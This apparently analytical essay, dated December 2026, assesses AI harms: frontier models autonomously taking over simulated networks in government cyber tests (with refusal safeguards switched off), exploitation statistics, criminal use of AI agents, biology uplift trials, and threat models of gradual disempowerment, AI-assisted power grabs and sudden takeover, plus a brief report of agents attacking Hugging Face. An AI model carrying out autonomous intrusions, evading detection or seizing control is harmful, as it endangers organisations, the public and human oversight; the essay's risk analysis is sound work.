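Part of the gap exists because testers used two versions of the model. Some of the first results were for an early version that was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, while Glasswing's partners received a much stronger one in April. In the results available in early May, no model had completed Cooling Tower, a simulated network built by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models. When AISI tested the April version, that version completed the network in three of ten attempts, and every other model still failed.

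Several of the tests were also nearly saturated. *How good is Mythos?* presented results from CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 old flaws, as the strongest evidence against a big jump. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. Epoch AI suspects that these scores are close to the real maximum, partly because some of the tasks are too vague to solve. By June, Epoch could add two harder benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which showed a wide gap between the models. A median can hide such a gap. If a model is zero, zero, one, eight and ten months ahead on five tests, its median lead is one month, even if the first three tests were too easy to show a larger lead.

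Epoch's estimate deserves more weight because it uses the stronger version and harder tests, though its interval includes both a modest lead and an enormous one. It also provides little evidence about the ability to find flaws. There was no unsaturated public benchmark for that, so Epoch looked at the flaws that 21 large organisations had disclosed. The number of serious ones was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

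Much of that apparent jump may come from the great deal of extra searching that Glasswing paid for, since older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already searched their code with other AI tools, and Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was more impressed and rated the model on par with elite security researchers. Epoch concludes that the model's main advantages in discovery are that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious.

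Progress in hacking has also sped up over a longer period. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that models' time horizon on security tasks, at an 80% success rate, was doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold a year. By February 2026 it had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year, and newer models have since surpassed its projections. Models were therefore already improving faster than AISI had thought before Mythos Preview took its lead in exploits.

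### The Zero Energy test

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, and expected it to challenge models for some time. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it had no weak route planted for models to find. Two OpenAI models defeated it the first time AISI used it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both took over the network in every completed run without human help, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

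Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and needed 15.4 hours and $168. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its networks before.

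The test differed from a real attack in several ways that Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, though no passwords.
- The network had automatic defences, but no security staff were watching it or responding.
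- It was smaller than most company networks and had no real users, which left the models less to search but also fewer ways in.

AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" because the models may be capable of more than they showed. That is fair for simulated networks, but the models might do worse against a live company whose staff can cut them off.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, found that the model was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at breaking into systems but hardly better at avoiding detection. It went undetected in 52% of its attempts at the relevant tasks, against 51% for Sol. Irregular thought GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but did not see it succeed against fully hardened targets.

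All-or-nothing scoring may have made the change from no successes to a perfect record look more abrupt than it was, as it did on ExploitBench. On Irregular's tests of finding and exploiting flaws, average success rose only from 85% for Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra. AISI adds that Sol might have succeeded on Zero Energy with more time or different instructions.

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for hacking, but it rates both GPT-6.2 models "Critical", the top level of its framework. OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it can either create working attacks on unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. AISI says its result supports the rating, particularly the second part of the definition. Irregular's finding suggests the opposite for GPT-6 Astra, perhaps because the two groups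 have different standards for calling a target hardened.

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI launched it within days, with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who wanted fuller access. The test gave OpenAI a warning before release, but customers' security teams got that warning only when the test became public on 1 December, two weeks after the launch.

### Flaws found and flaws exploited

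Disclosed software flaws usually receive a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVEs in 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to people searching code with AI, and says the share of flaws that attackers exploit is steady at about 1.4%.

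A steady share would not be reassuring on its own, because the number of exploited flaws would still have doubled with the total. At 1.4%, attackers would exploit about 670 of 48,150 flaws and about 1,400 of 100,222.

More detailed figures suggest a smaller rise. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* found first evidence of exploitation for 495 flaws in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the flaws published in that period, down from 1.9% a year earlier. Attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, which VulnCheck describes as level with 2024 and 2025. The journalist Martin Hinton (2026) reports in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* that additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws grew by 37% while published flaws grew by 105%. On those figures, additions to the list fell by a third as a share of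 published flaws.

AI has exposed software flaws much faster than attackers have exploited them. Microsoft issued 1,415 security advisories in its October update, compared with about 100 a month before June, and attackers had already exploited only one of the flaws. Many of the new discoveries were in old code, and researchers at Cisco Talos, a security group, expect the surge to level off once AI has worked through that code. Flaws discovered by AI are not unusually attractive to attackers either. VulnCheck found evidence of exploitation for 14 of 1,061 such flaws (1.3%).

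The 1.4% figure is much less useful for estimating damage. It counts flaws, and one flaw in a popular program can expose thousands of companies. It misses attacks that nobody has detected, and evidence of exploitation often appears long after a flaw becomes public. Discovering many trivial flaws also lowers the share without making anyone safer. Most importantly, many break-ins don't involve a CVE, so the figure would not change if criminals used an AI agent to try leaked passwords at ten thousand companies.

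Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing how fast vulnerabilities are found and exploited.

### The defenders' head start

Project Glasswing can work only if defenders repair their software before attackers get an equally good model. In 2025 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were six to ten months behind the frontier at hacking. The Decoder reports that AISI now puts the lag at about four months overall and seven on one of its simulated networks. If that lag applied to Mythos Preview, attackers could have downloaded an equally good model between August and November 2026, although AISI cautions that open models may not match the latest jumps so quickly. Open models can also be much cheaper to run. A test run that cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 cost $1.19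 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Repairs have been slow. Someone has to confirm each flaw, report it to the software's maintainers and write a fix, and then every user has to install it. By late July, Project Glasswing had reported over 23,000 findings, of which 126 had become published CVEs (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). By 9 November, VulnCheck credited Anthropic with 442 CVEs. VulnCheck's review of Anthropic's public ledger that month counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. These numbers probably understate the progress, because some findings may be duplicates and maintainers sometimes fix flaws quietly, but finding flaws is no longer the slowest part of the job.

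Slow repair becomes more dangerous as AI gets better at developing exploits, because attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw. Suppose attackers need 30 days after a fix is published to develop an attack, and a hospital takes 40 days to install the fix. The hospital is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days, the hospital is exposed for 38. Epoch AI expects that if Mythos-level skills become widely available, organisations will have to repair flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

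Defenders have some advantages, since they can search their code before they release it and a flaw stays fixed once repaired. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks attackers will, at least for now. Defenders can't use AI agents as freely. A criminal loses little if an agent crashes a server by mistake, but a hospital can't safely let one experiment on its patient records.

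### Attacks so far

The NCSC's warnings became more concrete in November 2026. On 3 November its head spoke of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, though experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the number of new flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the agency said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

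*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes how criminals take software that security teams wrote to test their own defences, connect it to a cheap open model or to illegally resold access to a closed one, and let the resulting agents search for a way in. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October. The agents work quickly, search exhaustively, and cost little to run at scale.

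So far the agents have exploited only familiar weaknesses, such as a forgotten access key. The NCSC says ordinary precautions would prevent nearly all of the attacks, and that the agents are easy to detect because they make so much noise. It gives no count of the attacks, so some of the rise may come from criminals who would have attacked anyway and have switched tools. But statistics on exploited flaws miss this kind of break-in, so the agency's observation is compatible with VulnCheck's less alarming figures.

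In December the NCSC called the latest models *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability*. That is accurate for capability, since exploit development jumped in April and by November models could complete whole attacks that a model from July could not. Actual damage has risen, as far as anyone can tell, but there is no good evidence that it jumped. More people can now attempt serious attacks and many of their targets are slow to repair, so the risk for the coming year is almost certainly higher than it was a year ago, though nobody has measured by how much.

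Advocates therefore have solid evidence for ranking cyberattacks high among near-term harms. The evidence is weaker for the catastrophic cases they fear most, such as an attack that shuts down power and hospitals across a country for weeks. Such an attack would require agents to overcome active defenders, which Zero Energy did not test.

### Uplift trials in biology

In biology the main question is *uplift*, or how much more a person can do with an AI model than with the tools they already had. An uplift trial randomly divides people into two groups. One group can use a model as well as the internet, and the other has only the internet. Both attempt the same task, either a written plan or work in a laboratory, and graders score the results. If 30% succeed with the model and 20% without it, the uplift is

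30% ÷ 20% = 1.5

Companies first tested their models with written tasks. OpenAI ran a trial of GPT-4 in early 2024 with 50 biologists and 50 students. In May 2025 Anthropic published a smaller trial in which people had up to two days to draft a plan, with or without Claude Opus 4. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested beginners on eight sets of computer-based problems, some of which required programming.

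*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the most realistic public trial. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks in a real laboratory to work alone on five tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus. Half of the participants could use the leading models of mid-2025, with some of the usual safety filters switched off.

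| Trial | People | Task | Result with the model, compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4, 2024 | 100 | Written answers | 0.88 points higher out of 10 for biologists and 0.25 for students, neither clearly different from chance |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, 2025 | About ten per group | Written plan | Scores about 2.5 times as high |
| *LLM Novice Uplift*, 2026 | 57 | Computer-based problems | About four times as accurate |
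| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 | Laboratory work | 5.2% completed the main sequence, against 6.6% without the model |

The tasks and scoring differ too much to treat these results as one trend. But models made a large difference on written and computer-based tasks, and little or no difference to who completed the laboratory work.

Only nine people finished the main sequence, four with a model and five without, so the laboratory trial could easily have missed a real effect. Its result is consistent with the model group's success rate being anywhere from a quarter of the internet group's to 2.6 times as high. When Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks, they estimated an uplift of about 1.4 on a typical task, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with a model were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and those who succeeded at growing cells did so about six days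 sooner. These findings suggest a modest benefit that is not visible in the headline result.

The participants' experience helps explain why the benefit was not larger. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for routine procedures, but often recommended the wrong materials for a task that needed detailed genetic analysis. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with access to the models came to think less of them, while people without access became more convinced that a model would have helped.

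### How companies classify the danger

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under ASL-3, a stricter set of protections than it had used before. It had judged that an uplift of up to 2.8 would keep the added risk acceptable and that an uplift of five or more would add significant risk. The model scored about 2.5, just inside the acceptable range, but Anthropic did not think it could rule out the danger. Two months later OpenAI rated its ChatGPT agent "High" for biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a beginner create a known biological or chemical threat, though OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this.

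Both decisions were precautions, so they are weak evidence that the danger had arrived. They did lead to safeguards, including filters that block dangerous requests. More recently, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra is much harder to trick into unsafe answers than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the company can make the model more cautious with users it suspects. As with persuasion, such safeguards do little to stop someone who has downloaded an open-weight model.

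### Skill, materials and the worst case

The main objection to ranking biological weapons so high is that information was never the hardest part of making them. A weapon-maker also needs practical skill, equipment and materials that suppliers may refuse to sell. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult with trained scientists, tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s and is not known to have killed anyone with them. The laboratory trial supports this objection, since most of the beginners failed even with a fully stocked laboratory and unlimited attempts.

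People who worry about biological weapons can reply that the trial tested models from mid-2025. Some of the obstacles were model errors, such as recommending the wrong materials, and newer models may make fewer of them. Models that can examine photographs may also get better at explaining why an experiment failed, which is part of what an experienced colleague provides. Beginners may also be the wrong people to study, because a trained biologist who lacks one piece of expertise might gain more from AI than a student who lacks all of it.

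The *International AI Safety Report* found it hard to judge how far material barriers still hold people back. The question remains unsettled because answering it would take a series of laboratory trials using the same tasks with successive models. Until researchers run those trials, claims about whether the danger has jumped will depend heavily on tests done at a desk.

The ranking depends even more on numbers that no trial can measure. Suppose, for illustration, that a deliberate pandemic killing 20 million people has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, which gives an expected toll of 2,000 deaths a year. If AI raised that chance 1.4-fold, it would add 800 expected deaths a year, and a 2.6-fold rise would add 3,200. If the starting chance were 1 in 100, the same two increases would add 80,000 and 320,000. Changing the guess about the starting chance matters far more than moving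 from the middle to the top of the range that Hong and colleagues estimated.

Models' knowledge of biology has improved a great deal, but the public trials can't show whether it improved in a jump. The risk of a biological attack has probably risen somewhat, mainly from people who already have some skill. No one is publicly known to have caused mass deaths with a biological weapon that AI helped to make. Advocates rank biological weapons high mainly because the worst case is so large and a single successful attack could be enough to cause it. That is a reasonable basis for safeguards and for screening sales of dangerous materials, but advocates have much thinner evidence for this risk than for cyberattacks.

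## How near-term harms could lead to lasting catastrophe

Several researchers think a harm that could never end civilisation by itself might make another catastrophe more likely or harder to survive. They therefore think it is a mistake to score harms such as job loss, disinformation and extinction separately, as rankings usually do. They give different explanations of how one harm would contribute to another, and each explanation needs different evidence.

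### Harms that raise other risks

An *existential risk factor* is something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or leaves people less able to respond to one, without necessarily being a catastrophe itself. The philosopher Toby Ord, who popularised the idea, gives war between great powers as an example. Humanity would probably survive the war, but the countries fighting it might turn to nuclear or biological weapons.

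A few months before ChatGPT came out, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argued in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that AI was already a risk factor. They were thinking mostly of recommendation algorithms and facial recognition. Rivalry over AI could make nuclear war more likely, draw money and attention away from other dangers, and tempt developers to neglect safety. Social media feeds that reward anger and falsehood could make people less willing to follow health advice in a pandemic or to agree on climate policy. Surveillance could help a repressive government stay in power indefinitely.

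They gave no probabilities, but a hypothetical example shows how a risk factor could rank highly. Suppose nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and misaligned AI each have a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, and public distrust raises each chance to 1.1%. Distrust then adds about 0.4 percentage points to the total risk, which is more than a separate danger with a 0.3% chance of causing such a catastrophe would add, even though distrust may never kill anyone directly.

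The result depends entirely on the assumed increase of a tenth, which nobody has measured. Almost anything that weakens governments, including high inflation, is a risk factor to some degree. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen identify plausible routes from today's AI to existential risk, but they don't show how much any of them matters.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that ordinary harms from AI could add up to a catastrophe. The usual view, which she calls the *decisive* hypothesis, is that a single abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, ends humanity or its prospects. Under her *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually minor but together can change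 the climate.

Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fakes have made public debate almost impossible, and criminals break into homes through networked fridges and mirrors. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. A healthier society might have got through the same blackout, but people who no longer trust what they read can't cooperate to restore order, and governments overwhelmed at home stumble into wars abroad.

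This is a threshold effect, in which damage builds up gradually until it causes a sudden collapse. It is harder to explain why nobody could recover. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that many civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is so interconnected that a failure in one region can spread everywhere, as the disruption from COVID-19 did. But most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years, partly because the same connections carried vaccines and supplies. Her scenario makes a global disaster easier to imagine, but it doesn't show that the survivors could never rebuild.

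### When harms interact

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, splits a similar argument into three claims. AI will cause several distinct harms, those harms will do far more damage together than they would separately, and the total could be large enough for an existential catastrophe. The second claim is what makes the situation a *polycrisis* and not just a long list of problems:

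harm from A and B together > harm from A alone + harm from B alone

Near-term harms can lead to lasting catastrophe when one harm weakens society's ability to deal with another. Suppose a wave of cyberattacks would cost $100 billion if nobody responded, and a good response normally prevents 90% of the damage, leaving $10 billion. A disinformation campaign costs $5 billion by itself, but it also makes people ignore official warnings, so the response prevents only 70% of the damage from the cyberattacks. The attacks then cost $30 billion and the total is $35 billion, compared with $15 billion if the two harms had not interacted.

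Bales describes four ways in which AI could weaken society's response:

- Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest, especially if ambitious people feel shut out of the elite.
- Repeated emergencies could use up money, staff and patience, much as COVID-19 left British hospitals with little spare capacity.
- Rich people who can pay for private hospitals and gated communities would have less reason to fix public problems.
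- Disinformation could prevent people from agreeing on what the problems are.

Harms can also offset each other. Bales notes that a dramatic AI accident might lead to rules that prevent other harms. He mostly sets such cases aside because he is looking for ways things could go badly wrong, as NASA does when it plans a space mission. This is a sensible way to find weak points, but it doesn't establish how likely a failure is. Bales claims only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to study.

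### Losing influence without a collapse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe in which people slowly lose control of the economy, possibly without any collapse. The economy could grow for decades while this happened. No AI system would need to seek power, and each one could do exactly what its owner asked.

They start from two ways people keep institutions working for them. One is deliberate, through voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The other is simply being needed. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so both have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate.

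If AI becomes better or cheaper at most of this work, competition will push companies and governments to use it, and those that refuse will fall behind. Institutions will then have less reason to give people what they want. Deliberate ways of applying pressure, such as strikes, will also weaken if employers can replace strikers with software. Companies that have grown rich from AI can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, so as people lose economic influence, they will also lose political and cultural influence.

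In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call *relative disempowerment*, people live comfortably but have little say in how the world is run. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for preventing this, and that making AI systems obey their designers would not be enough.

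According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), disempowerment is permanent only if people lose meaningful influence and never again have a realistic way to get it back. Depending on AI isn't enough by itself, since people often delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules.

### From job loss to lost influence

If people are losing their economic importance, the labour market should eventually show it. So far the signs are limited to young workers and perhaps to pay, and recent US figures don't look like mass replacement by AI. The US economy lost 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected it to gain more than 90,000. But unemployment was 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026). Part of that fall came from a smaller labour force, which shrank by a million over the year,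 according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). One economist attributed the weak demand for new jobs to an ageing workforce and lower immigration.

The best evidence of harm to young workers comes from the records of ADP, the largest US provider of payroll software. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, after allowing for problems that affected whole companies, while employment of experienced workers was stable. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Smith, 2026) reports that the gap had widened to 19% by August 2026, though the researchers still saw no widespread displacement.

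In contrast, Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. The result held when they included people who said they wanted a job but were left out of the official figures. Both findings could be right, because a graduate who can't get a programming job and works in a shop instead widens the employment gap in programming without becoming unemployed.

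Evidence from France is consistent with this. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported in *Generative AI* in October 2026 that companies had cut permanent hiring of young people most in occupations where AI can do or assist with the work. But fewer contracts were also ending, and total employment at companies that used AI heavily did not differ significantly from that at other companies.

The evidence on pay is contradictory. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study by the investment firm Apollo, found a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations and no detectable effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with companies mainly adjusting the number of young people they employed rather than pay. The difference matters because falling pay would be a more direct sign that workers are losing bargaining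 power.

The next step, a lasting fall in demand for human work of all kinds, has not happened. AI could also raise demand for the tasks it can't do and create new tasks, as computers created jobs in IT support. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. In that period, employers would still need many people, who would still have some bargaining power.

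If demand did fall, governments might come to depend on AI companies for revenue. If taxes on wages supplied $80 of every $100 a government collects, a strike by half the workforce would cost it $40. If they supplied only $10, the same strike would cost it $5, and the government could more easily wait it out.

The closest real example is the *rentier state*, which gets most of its money from a resource such as oil rather than from its citizens' work. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) attributes "abject poverty" in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman to this arrangement. But Saudi Arabia and Oman are fairly rich. Their rulers allow little political opposition, which makes the two countries better examples of relative disempowerment. Norway also earns a great deal from oil but is one of the world's most democratic countries, probably because it had strong democratic institutions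 before it found the oil. The comparison suggests that AI wealth could protect rulers from their citizens, but that a country's prior political system matters a great deal.

*Token Taxes* proposes taxing AI use now, while governments still have a reason to look after their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if people live on payments from the state, it gains power over them just as they lose their power over it. A tax could therefore provide people with income without restoring their influence over the state.

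### From concentrated power to permanent rule

The second route begins with control over AI. Bales notes that a handful of countries, chiefly the United States and China, develop most advanced models. Companies can also pressure governments. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine before the parties reached a deal. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen add that AI surveillance has spread to every major region of the world, including some advanced democracies.

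These are concentrations of power, but not yet seizures of it. To take over a country, a small group normally needs many others to obey it. In 1973 the Chilean army overthrew President Salvador Allende, even though his coalition had increased its share of the vote to 44% six months earlier. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses this coup as a precedent for a sudden AI takeover, but the coup is an even closer match for people using AI to seize power.

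Soldiers and police officers can also refuse to obey a dictator. Kulveit and colleagues argue that automated forces would remove this check, and that AI surveillance could identify protests early enough to stop them. The risk from automated forces is one reason 80,000 Hours ranks power grabs highly.

But Chile's dictatorship ended after 17 years. A permanent one would have to survive the deaths of its leaders, quarrels among their successors, foreign enemies and faults in its machines. AI might help with all of these, but no government has tried to rule this way, so there is no evidence about how long such a government could last.

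| Route | Step | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Companies employ fewer young people in work that AI can do | Observed in some data, but the size and cause are in dispute |
| Job loss | Demand for human work falls across the economy | Not observed |
| Job loss | Governments depend on AI profits more than on taxpayers | Conjecture, based on oil states |
| Job loss | People can never regain their influence | Conjecture |
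| Concentrated power | A few companies and countries lead in AI, and surveillance spreads | Observed |
| Concentrated power | Machines replace most soldiers, police and officials | Conjecture |
| Concentrated power | A small group uses them to seize power | Conjecture, though coups with human soldiers have often succeeded |
| Concentrated power | Nobody can ever remove the group | Conjecture |

Long chains of conjecture can be less likely than they sound. If a route has five steps and each has a 50% chance of following from the one before, the chance of reaching the end is about 3%. But earlier steps may make later ones more likely. If the first two steps each have a 50% chance and the last three each have a 90% chance, the chance of reaching the end is about 18%. Much of the disagreement is about whether early losses of influence make later ones much harder to stop.

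### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues treat people as onlookers. He argues that their scenarios are full of feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow or reverse the process. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines two decades later, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Workers threatened by AI are often highly skilled, which may help them organise. Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds in Europe, China and the United States, which makes a uniform worldwide loss of human influence less likely.

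*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, considers letting AI systems own property through a new kind of company. It argues that people will still be able to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI, and that they can tax AI companies to support those who lose their jobs.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that these remedies depend on influence that people may be losing. For example, elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to draft laws that hardly anyone understood. There is some historical support for this reply. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers achieved little directly. Workers later won rights partly because factories could not run without them. If AI removes the need for workers, those gains are weaker evidence that people could win similar ones again.

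The reply is much weaker for the next few years. People still have their votes, jobs and places in the army, and can use them to set limits before losing any of them, but whether they do depends on noticing the problem in time. Resistance could also be dangerous. Jedlička warns that the expectation of very advanced AI might cause a violent social conflict before the technology arrives. His criticism is therefore a reason to think a smooth decline is less likely, but not a reason to think the future is safe.

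### Theories that fit every outcome

It is hard to measure how harms interact. Kasirzadeh's scenario has five groups of harms, which can combine in 26 ways, ignoring their strength and order. Historians have few comparable collapses to study, and none involved AI. Kasirzadeh replies that complexity is an advantage of her approach because it leads researchers to look for early warning signs and test the interactions in simulations. That is a good research programme, but complexity won't be an advantage until the research produces a warning sign that works.

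A theory this broad may also fit any outcome. Rising unemployment looks like the start of disempowerment, but Kulveit and colleagues have said that prosperity could hide the loss of influence, so a booming economy fits too. Bales describes AI both weakening governments through unrest and giving dictators unprecedented control. He reconciles the two by saying they may happen in different countries, or one after the other. That is possible, but few observations could then count against his view.

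Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this by proposing measurements, such as the shares of national income that go to workers and to AI, and the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems make. These measurements would be more useful with specific predictions. For example, if AI came to do half of all office work over ten years while workers' share of income held steady and voters still regularly forced governments to change course, that would be strong evidence against gradual disempowerment. If instead workers' share fell sharply and legislatures stopped passing popular laws, the theory would be much more plausible.

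### Which harms move up

If the accumulative view is right, the most important harms are those that leave people less able to deal with other problems. Concentrated power rises most in priority, because it appears in all of these accounts and can block attempts to fix everything else. Bales suggests making it a priority for that reason. Surveillance and disinformation also rise in priority. Disinformation matters even if it never changes an election result, because people who can't agree on basic facts find it hard to respond to any emergency.

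Job loss also becomes a higher priority, because it could leave people without bargaining power even if generous benefits prevented most of the hardship that is the usual concern. A government would therefore have to protect people's influence as well as their income. Cyberattacks become more important as possible triggers of catastrophe. A harm that stays contained, such as a scam that empties a few bank accounts, rises much less in priority.

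Kasirzadeh also proposes different remedies for the two kinds of risk: central control of the most advanced AI to prevent a decisive catastrophe, and many separate bodies that monitor accumulating harm and share their findings, as financial regulators do. These remedies can conflict, because anyone who wanted to seize power would be tempted to take over an agency strong enough to control all advanced AI.

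People who expect a sudden takeover have a reason to keep their old ranking. Suppose gradual disempowerment would take 20 years. If the chance of a takeover is 5% a year, the chance of avoiding one for all 20 years is 36%. At 20% a year, the chance of avoiding one falls to about 1%, and the slower danger hardly matters. Protecting jobs would also do nothing to stop a superintelligence. Chin similarly notes that the main safeguards against a sudden loss of control come before anyone builds the dangerous system, while those against a gradual one mostly come after AI is in use.

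Bales gives them one reason to reconsider. A divided society that had already handed much of its government and army to AI would be easier to take over, so a less capable system could succeed. This should persuade someone who thinks the first dangerous AI will be only just strong enough to win, but it will not persuade someone who expects an AI so far ahead of humanity that even a united, well-run world could not resist it.

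## Whether concern about extinction draws attention from present harms

Anyone who thinks ordinary harms can add up to a catastrophe has a reason to work on those harms now. But many critics complain that, in practice, talk of extinction pushes present harms aside. Their claim is partly factual, so evidence can count for or against it.

### The complaint

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues answered the pause letter of March 2023 within days. The four had published a 2021 paper that called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that the models string words together without understanding them. They objected that the letter dwelt on hypothetical dangers and ignored harms that people and companies were already causing with AI, such as exploitation of workers and concentration of power.

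Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make a fuller case in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates how automated systems affect people. They say they take long-term risks seriously but reject the way longtermists rank them. In their view, counting everyone who might ever live lets extinction outweigh any harm to people alive today, while rights and dignity hardly count in this ranking because nobody knows how to quantify them.

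Loi and colleagues add that funding follows the same ranking. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, has put $336 million into AI safety research. Loi and colleagues also think extinction is a comfortable subject for AI companies, because profits continue if AI stays under control and won't matter if everyone is dead. A company can also look responsible by paying for safety research while it avoids answering for the damage it does now.

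The journalist Philip Ball thinks the warnings also hide who is to blame. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) follows the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in blaming OpenAI's poor security for its agents' attack on Hugging Face, while many reports said the agents had "gone rogue". Readers who blame "the AI" may never ask who at the company let the attack happen. Ball believes that Jacob Coxon and others who warn of extinction are sincere, but sincere warnings can still distract people.

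### What would have to be true

The complaint combines three claims: attention is limited, extinction takes some of it, and present harms get less as a result. Attention is obviously limited, since a parliament can debate only so many bills in a session. But extinction could take some of it without leaving less for present harms, because that attention may come from subjects that have nothing to do with AI.

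Suppose a newspaper prints 100 stories a month about AI, 90 on present harms and 10 on extinction. After a scare, it prints 40 on extinction. If the total stays at 100, stories on present harms fall to 60. If the scare makes editors more interested in AI and they print 150 stories, 110 are on present harms. The share on present harms falls from 90% to 73%, but their number rises, and the additional AI stories replace stories on other subjects, such as football or gardening.

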